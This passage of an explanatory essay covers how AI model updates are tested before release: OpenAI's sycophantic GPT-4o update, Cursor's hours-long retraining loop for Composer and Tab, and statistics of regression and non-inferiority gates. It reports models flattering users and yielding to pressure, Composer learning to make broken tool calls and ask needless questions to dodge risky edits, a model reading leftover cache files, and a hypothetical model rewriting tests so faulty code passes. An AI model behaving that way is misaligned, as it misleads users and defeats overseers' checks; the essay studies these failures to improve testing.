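But good ratings were poor evidence against this particular fault, because users tend to like flattery. Suppose that before any testing there is a 10% chance that an update is sycophantic, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Sycophantic updates win the A/B test 80% of the time and others 50% of the time. Testers object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of others. If the two results are otherwise independent, the odds after a win and an objection are

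$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.8}{0.5}\times\frac{0.6}{0.1}\approx 1.07,$$

or a probability of about 52%. Without the A/B result, the objection would have given only 40%. Under these invented figures, a win in the A/B test makes the testers' warning more worrying. It would count against the warning only if users disliked sycophancy enough to mark it down.

The warning may also have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem informally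 but did not record it in the review. Either way, OpenAI could have followed up the objection by comparing how often the old and new versions gave undeserved praise.

### A missing test, a biased trial and no rule for warnings

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A test at OpenAI would have needed enough suitable prompts to detect the behaviour, and a failed result would have had to be able to block a release. OpenAI had tests for deception, but failing them mostly could not block a release.

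A separate fault was that training rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then used much the same signal by counting thumbs. If users rate flattery too highly, that error raises both the training reward and the test result. Meta's heart predictor had the same weakness when used as a release gate. A larger test would have measured users' preference more precisely but would not have removed the bias. Whether users return each day is a different measure, but flattery can raise it too.

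The trial was also short. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An answer that pleases someone today may lead them to a bad decision next month, after a short trial has ended. Some users objected within days, but an average rating can rise even when a minority strongly dislikes the change.

OpenAI also had no rule for weighing a tester's unease against good numbers, so managers had to decide case by case. The company could have agreed beforehand that an objection would delay a release until someone had measured the suspected behaviour directly. This rule would delay some harmless updates, one in ten in the example above. It would still be needed alongside a sycophancy test, because the next unwanted behaviour might be one nobody had thought to test for.

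### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its A/B tests. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version in an "alpha" phase before release. OpenAI would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

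OpenAI published the sycophancy evaluations within a few months, in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, a report on the new models' safety testing. On fixed messages chosen to provoke sycophantic replies, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI was comparing it with the GPT-4o of that summer, not the version withdrawn in April.

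These figures are encouraging, particularly those from real traffic, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The card does not make clear whether the same grader produced the test results. If it did, the model's scores could have improved partly because it learned what that grader missed. A critic argues in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that training against a visible form of sycophancy may in the long run teach a model to flatter less noticeably.

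OpenAI has also tested at least one minor personality update for sycophancy. Users complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, and later in August 2025 the company made it warmer. In its announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures. In October, OpenAI updated the model again to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new tests, including one for emotional reliance.

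It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems now block releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can stop even the company's own staff from using a model. But OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident and because of Astra's hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat an update that made a model flatter its users.

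A more relevant case appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026). In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these are not the rates in ordinary use, but the increase was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that undesirable responses had not increased in online experiments. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

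As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a result from live use than to a warning. This time, though, the live experiment measured bad responses rather than approval, which makes it much better evidence. OpenAI also published the unfavourable result. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary traffic, and without knowing the experiment's size, readers cannot tell whether it could have detected a threefold increase. The card's table of contents has no entry for sycophancy, although the simulated conversations cover emotional reliance.

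OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce small updates. Its *Model Release Notes* list, for example, a March 2026 update that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI also disclosed there that when it shortened some of GPT-5.2's thinking times on 10 January 2026, it accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations, but few of the entries do. The notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026 do not mention an opt-in alpha phase, though OpenAI may have run one.

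According to the notes, OpenAI responded faster to another bad update in June 2025, withdrawing a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. This time, automated monitoring had detected the problem as an increase in content flags.

The commercial pressure to please users has continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January 2026, then "more measured and grounded in tone" in February.

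### Sycophancy in current models

Independent tests of newer models give very different results depending on how they measure sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found rates at or near zero on an older set of tests, such as whether a model retracts an answer when the user objects, and concludes that these tests are now too easy to distinguish between recent models. On a broader test of social sycophancy, which covers excessive efforts to protect the user's self-image, one measure classified half of Claude Haiku 4.5's ordinary answers as sycophantic. That sample had only ten prompts, so the true rate could be very different.

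Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models in longer conversations. Another language model played a user who sent five messages and adapted them to the replies, for instance by repeating a request or appealing to personal experience. A judge model assessed whether the assistant had yielded without good reason, given undeserved praise or failed in related ways. It separately assessed whether the assistant had acknowledged the user's feelings. The separation matters because a test that counts all sympathy as sycophancy would reward coldness.

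Across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, the models' failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so Astra and Grok performed about equally well. The most common fault was giving in to pressure when the user had offered no new evidence.

These rates do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a particular model had failed. They also relied on a single judge, although it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. They did not test GPT-4o, so the results cannot show how much better Astra is than the version OpenAI withdrew.

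In the study, 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply. A release test that checks only the first reply might therefore find little sycophancy in a model that gives in two messages later.

Correcting sycophancy can also cause a regression elsewhere. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to put accuracy first, Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in the 110 scenarios that tested how models respond to feelings, and all the other models became colder too. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced Astra's sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well in other settings.

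Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their judge to reward models during training or to filter training data, because models would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules. They also cite recent experiments in which models became sycophantic even after training on carefully filtered data. A company that filters its feedback before training would still need to test the finished model.

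## Cursor: a new model every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, made by a company of the same name. In March 2026 the company announced that it was retraining one of these models, Composer, on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. It was already updating a smaller model, Tab, every two hours or less. These appear to be the fastest feedback loops any company has publicly described. Such short cycles leave little time for the hands-on testing that OpenAI's staff did before releasing an update.

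Nearly all the evidence comes from Cursor itself, which sells the product and chose which results to publish. The company has left out an important fact before, when it announced Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users found out, and a co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

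### Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Tab predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it, and the developer can press the Tab key to accept. It runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

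$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose users accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions in the same situations and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. This is a good result if accurate, but Jain does not explain how Cursor made the comparison. Acceptance is also a weak test of quality, since a developer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

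### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is the change in the weights that would make $a$ more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction.

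The average is correct only for on-policy data, which is data produced by the model being trained. An update changes how often the model makes each suggestion, so the old logs contain suggestions in the wrong proportions. Engineers could reweight the logs, as they did for Alexa, but the weights become extreme for long pieces of text. Cursor instead releases each new version and collects fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle for Tab.

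Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that speed also matters because training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

Suppose Sorrel's users are happiest when it asks a question before drafting 15% of letters, and it currently asks before 5%. Each training step moves the rate by 30% of the gap measured from the logs. If engineers use the original logs for every step, each step adds three percentage points, because those logs still contain reactions to a rate of 5%.

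| Training steps | Original logs only | Fresh logs before each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 14% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 35% | 14.7% |

From the fourth step, training on the original logs pushes Sorrel past what its users want, while training on fresh logs slows the change as it approaches 15%. Fresh logs only help if the reward falls once Sorrel asks too many questions. If the reward keeps rising, frequent releases make Sorrel ask too many questions sooner.

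Fresh data doesn't limit the total change either. Small changes can add up, as they could in Alexa's router, and one release every five hours would mean about 1,750 releases a year.

### From a user's reaction to a new Composer

Composer is an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding sessions. Then, in the live loop, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor converts billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It runs the new version through several sets of tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

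Live feedback is harder to learn from than a simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplies computing infrastructure for Composer, explains why in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and engineers can see which attempts went better than usual. A real user sees only one attempt, so a complaint may mean that the answer was bad or that the task was unusually hard. Cursor therefore needs large batches of reactions before it can see progress, and users receive the bad attempts while they are trying to work.

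One of the release tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark's requests are short and often ambiguous, with a median length of 390 characters, and its reference solutions change a median of 181 lines of code. Cursor also has smaller evaluations for particular behaviours, including how a model handles ambiguous requests, whether it edits code when the user only asked a question, and how it responds to interruptions. Cursor does not say whether these can block a five-hourly release.

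CursorBench is probably a better guide to developers' work than public tests, whose answers often end up in training data, but private tests can leak too. Cursor's July 2026 post *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a later model trained with SpaceXAI. In a footnote, the company admits that the training data accidentally included a snapshot of its own code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. A similar leak in the live loop would make a release test easier to pass without making the model better for users.

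### Measuring how far the model has moved

Jackson and colleagues do not mention a limit on how far a live update may move Composer from an earlier version. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a KL penalty used in the simulated training and explains why it matters how the divergence is estimated.

Let $r$ be the probability of a reply under the reference model divided by its probability under the new one. The plain estimate averages $-\log r$ over the new model's replies. Many open-source programs average $(r-1)-\log r$ instead, which has the same expected value. This varies less than the plain estimate when the models are similar but far more when they differ a lot, so Cursor uses the plain estimate.

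For example, suppose an update reduces the share of Sorrel's letters that include a deadline reminder from 10% to 0.01%, a divergence of about 0.10 nats. In a sample of 1,000 letters, the plain estimate will almost always be close to 0.10. Nine times in ten, the sample will contain no reminders and the alternative will give about 0.005, so a company using it would usually conclude that almost nothing had changed. If the sample contains one reminder, the alternative will give about 1.0.

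### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B testing an earlier version, Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and an edit that stays in the code is better evidence than a click on "accept". But the post gives no sample sizes, margins of error, starting rates or test duration. The measures may also be related, since people who wait less may complain less even if the code is no better.

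The first measure can rise because the model avoids difficult work. Suppose Composer makes 800 safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 200 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. In total, users keep 800 of the 1,000 edits, or 80%. If Composer asks a question instead of making half of the risky edits, users keep 760 of 900, or 84%. The score improves, but users get 40 fewer edits that they wanted. Cursor later found Composer doing something very similar.

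### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by making tool calls, which are structured instructions to read a file or run a command. A call with a formatting mistake doesn't work. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for failures that involved one.

Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing some task. A real attempt has an expected reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, while a broken call brings no reward or penalty. Training made failed attempts less probable, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, other actions became more probable. Broken calls therefore became more common without being rewarded, because nothing in the training data made them less probable.

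The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, if a broken call also scores −1, attempting the task is always at least as good as making a broken call.

A penalty may still have little effect in a long session. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) points out that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. To train that model, engineers inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and recorded how it changed the model's probabilities. They then trained the model to produce similar probabilities at that step without the hint.

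### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. The model could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of those questions were useful, because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the share of replies containing edits falls steeply without a correction.

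Cursor does not describe the quirk, but a simple rule could produce the same effect. Suppose an edit earns a positive reward if it does better than the average edit and a negative one if it does worse, while asking a question earns zero. Suppose also that three equally common kinds of request lead to edits that users keep 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. The 50% edits are below average, so the model learns to ask questions instead. The average then rises to 80%, which puts the 70% edits below average, and the model soon stops making those too, leaving only the safest third. Fresh data would not prevent this, because the remaining risky edits would still be below average.

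Cursor caught the problem by monitoring Composer's behaviour and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. The post does not explain the change or say how far the rate had fallen. It credits monitoring rather than the release tests, which suggests that some affected versions had passed them. That could easily happen if the tests compared each version only with the one before, since a drop of half a percentage point per release adds up to about 17 points a week. The evaluation for unwanted editing would not have caught the decline, since a model that never edits passes it.

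### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but claim that the hacking is more likely to be caught. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users who need to finish their work will object. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

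Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and try tricks to earn more reward there. A trick that depends on a flaw in the simulation won't work on a developer's own computer.

But in both of Cursor's examples, the reward did not capture what users wanted. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed people, but the engineers were discarding those training examples, so the model could not learn from their annoyance. Unnecessary questions are less obviously a fault, and a user who gets one may simply answer it. In both cases staff had to find the flaw and change the training system.

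Users are even less help against a hack that pleases them. Suppose a developer asks Composer to fix a program that fails a test, and it rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes. The developer sees the test pass, keeps the edit and doesn't complain. The bug may appear three weeks later, but Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By the time anyone objects, training may have rewarded the edit and Cursor may have released a hundred more versions. Programming does have an advantage over letter-writing, because users complain immediately about code that won't run. Live feedback is therefore most useful against faults that users notice quickly, and it can reinforce those they notice late or never.

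Simulated training is also better protected against cheating than the argument implies. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, an AI agent deleted a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. The model once recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor found this and similar workarounds with automated monitoring tools, without relying on user complaints.

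### What Cursor has not published

Jackson and colleagues do not state what result would block a release, how many tasks each version is tested on, how many versions have failed, or whether Cursor has ever rolled one back. Running the same tests more than 30 times a week gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. In the interview, Cassano declined to describe the reward signal.

The post also does not describe an audit log, which is especially important at this speed. If a fault appeared suddenly last week, any of about 33 versions could have introduced it. Engineers could find the faulty version in six tests by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range, but only if they had kept every version and had a reliable way to reproduce the fault. They would also need to know which version had served each user.

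RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source system for similar training, suggests trying the loop first on users who have opted in to experiments with new models. This would limit how many people get a bad version, but volunteers may react differently from other users.

It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cursor's posts about Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 do not mention it, though the Grok 4.5 post says that training used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). If the loop continues, it has probably slowed, because agents now work longer before a user sees the result. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes training weighted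 towards problems that take many hours, and Cassano had expected longer tasks to make Cursor update less often.

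## What a regression test can and cannot show

Cursor does not say how many tasks a new version of Composer must attempt before release. The number matters because a test score is an estimate. If Sorrel writes an acceptable letter for 83% of the requests in a small test, its rate over all similar requests could easily be 80% or 86%. If a company ignores this uncertainty, its release test will pass or block some versions by luck. The company can use statistics to work out how large a test has to be and what a pass means, but only for behaviour that the test measures. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so no sample size would have helped.

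### How many items a test needs

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that adapts continuous integration, the practice of testing software automatically whenever a programmer changes it, to machine learning. Engineers write a condition, for example that the new version must be at least two points more accurate than the old one, and state how reliable the answer must be. The system then calculates how many labelled test items, meaning items with a correct answer supplied by a person, they need.

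The basic calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate an accuracy to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of missing by more than that in one direction, a test needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

items. For one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is $\ln 20/(2\times 0.01^2)$, or about 15,000. Raising the confidence to 99.99% brings it to 46,000, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four.

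Comparing two versions takes more test items if the engineers estimate each accuracy separately. The two errors can add up, so each estimate must be accurate to half a point. The engineers must also divide the 5% risk of error between the two estimates. Together, these requirements raise the number of items needed to about 74,000.

Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by relying on a new version usually resembling the old one. If the two give different answers on at most 10% of items, the difference in accuracy varies much less from sample to sample, so a sharper inequality applies. Items on which the versions agree don't need labels because they cannot affect the difference. To estimate the difference to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence, the team needs about 22,000 items but labels only 2,188 of them. At five seconds a label, that takes about three hours.

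The researchers tried the system on eight successive versions of a program that recognises emotions in text. The simple formula required 44,268 items, while the improved method worked with the 5,509 available. The system chose the seventh version over the eighth, in line with their accuracy on the test.

The labelling trick works less well for an assistant that writes freely. Two versions of Sorrel rarely write the same letter, so someone would have to judge nearly every pair. At five minutes per letter, even 2,188 letters would take about 180 hours. A company can use a language model as the judge, but if the model consistently overrates flattery, a larger sample will not correct the error.

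### Testing both versions on the same items

Suppose Sorrel's company runs the old and new versions on the same 2,000 requests, and the outcome changes on 4% of them. The new version gains 40 items and loses 40. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses among $n$ items, the standard error of the net change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

here $\sqrt{80}/2000$, or 0.45 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.9 points either way.

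If the company had instead tested each version on its own set of 2,000 requests, and both had succeeded 80% of the time, the interval would have been 2.5 points either way. Matching the precision of the paired test would take eight times as many requests. Pairing helps because some requests are hard for both versions and others are easy for both, and this variation cancels out when both versions answer the same requests.

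McNemar's test is a standard method for such data. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a gate for model updates, lists it as the way to compare two finished models on the same observations. The test ignores items whose outcome didn't change and calculates how often a split between gains and losses at least as uneven as the one observed would occur if both were equally likely. With 80 changes, a split of 50 to 30 or more uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

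Most assistants choose their words partly at random, which complicates regression testing of language models. If a version handles a request correctly 90% of the time, then 18% of the time one of two runs will be correct and the other won't. A company counting changes between versions should therefore also compare the old version with itself. Sheng and Lu avoided the problem by making each model always choose its most probable next piece of text. They also cite a proposal to run each version repeatedly and compare changes between versions with the variation between runs of the same version.

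### Losses that the average hides

The change in accuracy equals the gains minus the losses, divided by the number of items. An update that gains 100 items and loses 100 therefore gets the same score as one that changes nothing. But a user whose letters are among the losses has a worse assistant, and other users' gains don't help them.

Each loss is a negative flip, and publications calculate the flip rate differently. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of items the old version got right, while *MUSCLE*, a 2024 Apple study by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, divides by all items. Sorrel's rate in the earlier example is 5% by Sheng and Lu's method and would be 4% by Apple's.

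Echterhoff and colleagues replaced one open language model with its successor, retrained a small adapter for each task and counted the flips. These are some of their results:

| Update and task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, language understanding | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, school maths | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% |
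| Phi 1.5 to 2, language understanding | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, language understanding | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% |

The first update barely changed accuracy, but one item in ten went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right. In the maths test, the new version of Vicuna scored higher overall but failed 43% of the problems that the old one had solved. Flips were generally most common when accuracy changed little, so a company looking only at average accuracy would not notice them.

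These updates replaced the whole underlying model, so a monthly round of training on feedback would probably cause fewer flips. The number of flips also depends on how a flip is defined. For summaries, the researchers counted any drop in a continuous score as a flip, and 49% of summaries flipped when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. Many of these drops may have been too small for a reader to notice.

Newer models still show the effect. Sheng and Lu tested five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The old models solved between 43 and 125 problems in one programming set, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of the old model's successes. Low confidence in the old model did not fully explain the new failures, so a company cannot find them all by retesting only the items its assistant was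 unsure about.

Developers can train a model to reduce negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter to imitate the old model wherever the adapter predicted the wrong next piece of text, and the new model elsewhere. In the Llama update, this cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of items and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The method helped little when the new model was already far better than the old one. It also needs correct answers to train on, and the researchers warn that it could pass on the old model's biases.

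A flip inside one component may not change the answer the user sees. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when developers replace a retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model to read. One new retriever missed the relevant passage for 143 questions where the old one had found it, but only 24 of the final answers went from right to wrong. In most of the other cases, the model had already been answering incorrectly. A gate should therefore test the complete assistant as well as its parts.

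### How much testing a rare behaviour needs

A test of 2,000 items will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ for small $p$. Setting this to 5% gives $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So if a test finds no failures, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. A company needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence.

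Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If Sorrel's users write two million letters a month, that rate means 200 bad letters a month. The test conversations must also resemble real use, and the judge must detect the bad behaviour when it occurs. A judge that misses half the cases doubles the number of test conversations needed, from 30,000 to 60,000.

Showing that an update has made a rare behaviour more common takes still more data. The company would need about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Test designers need fewer conversations if they use prompts that provoke the behaviour, as OpenAI did in its simulated conversations about self-harm. However, the results do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

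*RADE* proposes a fixed cap on the probability of each severe failure, so that a gain in usefulness cannot make up for exceeding the cap. By the rule of three, verifying a cap of one in a million takes three million conversations without that failure. In practice, this means monitoring the assistant after release or relying on a separate safeguard.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

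Many release gates pass an update unless a test finds a statistically significant loss, so a worse update is more likely to pass when the test is smaller. Suppose a new version of Sorrel is two percentage points worse than the old one, the company tests both on 200 requests, and the two versions get different outcomes on 10% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4.4 points either way, so the test would miss the loss 86% of the time.

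A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any loss is small. The company first chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and releases the update only if the lower confidence limit for the change rules out a loss that large. In the earlier test with 2,000 requests and equal gains and losses, the one-sided 95% limit is a loss of 0.74 points, so the update would pass with a margin of one point but fail with a margin of half a point.

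Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both kinds of gate. The update they simulated improved 31 groups of test items and made one group 2.2 points worse, exceeding the company's limit of 2 points. With 512 items per group, the gate that tested for significant harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority gate released it in 2.6%. The update was only 0.2 points beyond the limit, so few of these releases would have been disastrous, but the first gate offered almost no protection at that limit.

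Testing more groups made the first gate worse at detecting real harm, because avoiding false alarms across 32 groups requires stronger evidence of harm in each one. The non-inferiority gate doesn't need this correction. To be released, a bad update would have to pass the test in the group it harms, which happens at most 5% of the time.

This protection can also block good updates. If a harmless update has a 95% chance of passing in each of 32 independent groups, its chance of passing all of them is only 19%. A company can raise that chance by collecting more test items, but it may need a great many. The Hoeffding method, which makes few assumptions, needs about 15,000 items per group to estimate a paired difference to within two points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a public dataset of digits, the gate kept the old model every time, even when the new one was better on average, because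 there was too little test data.

The company also has to decide how much loss it will tolerate. A one-point margin may be too loose for legal dates and needlessly strict for the choice between "Dear" and "Hello". Setting the margin before seeing the results prevents managers from widening it to save an update they like.

### How a series of acceptable updates can lower quality

Each non-inferiority test permits a small loss, so a series of them can permit a large one. With a one-point margin, Sorrel could lose almost 12 points over twelve monthly updates, much as repeated small changes could add up in Alexa's router. Researchers on drug trials call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

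In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software that keeps changing after approval. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it lost no more than five points on either measure and improved on at least one.

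In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the one before on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. The rule allows each step, but after two steps both measures are 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version.

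| Approval policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing with the original prevented bio-creep there but did badly in the second simulation, because the original was so weak that a version could lose much of the later progress and still pass. Only the last policy did well in both simulations.

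Under that policy, a candidate is first compared with the oldest approved version and moves on to the next only if it passes. Since testing stops at the first failure, the extra comparisons do not raise the risk of a wrong approval. Feng and colleagues also limit the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each candidate's tests use some of this error budget, which becomes available again when the tests leave the window. A manufacturer that submits many candidates therefore has to meet a stricter standard for each.

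A second proposed policy is for products that can tolerate an occasional drop in performance. It enlarges the budget whenever a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer with real improvements can release more quickly.

Strict policies delay good updates. When every candidate was four points better than the current version, comparing candidates with all approved versions led to almost the same final sensitivity as comparing them with only the latest one. But average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3% under the stricter policy and 77.1% under the other, because users waited longer for each improvement.

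The results come from 50 runs of each simulation, mostly with patients who did not change over time. When Feng and colleagues made candidates look better than the current version at some times and worse at others, the strict policy approved bad ones, and final sensitivity was 63.3%, against 77.3% for the original. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution. An assistant's users and their requests change, so its developer cannot rely on those guarantees for long. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

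### How a test set loses its value

A company that tries many candidates on the same items and releases one that passes will sometimes release one that should have failed but passed by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the permitted loss. When each had at most a 5% chance of passing and the company could release any that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3%.

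Developers can also learn from the results. Suppose Sorrel fails on legal dates, the engineers train it on more legal dates, and it then passes the same test. It may have become better at dates in general, or only at the kinds of date in the test. Even if the engineers see only "pass" or "fail", they use that information when they keep the changes that passed and drop the others.

Renggli and colleagues allow for this by counting the possible histories. After $H$ tests there are $2^H$ sequences of passes and failures, and each could have led the developers to a different model. Dividing $\delta$ by $2^H$ protects against all of them. The required number of items becomes

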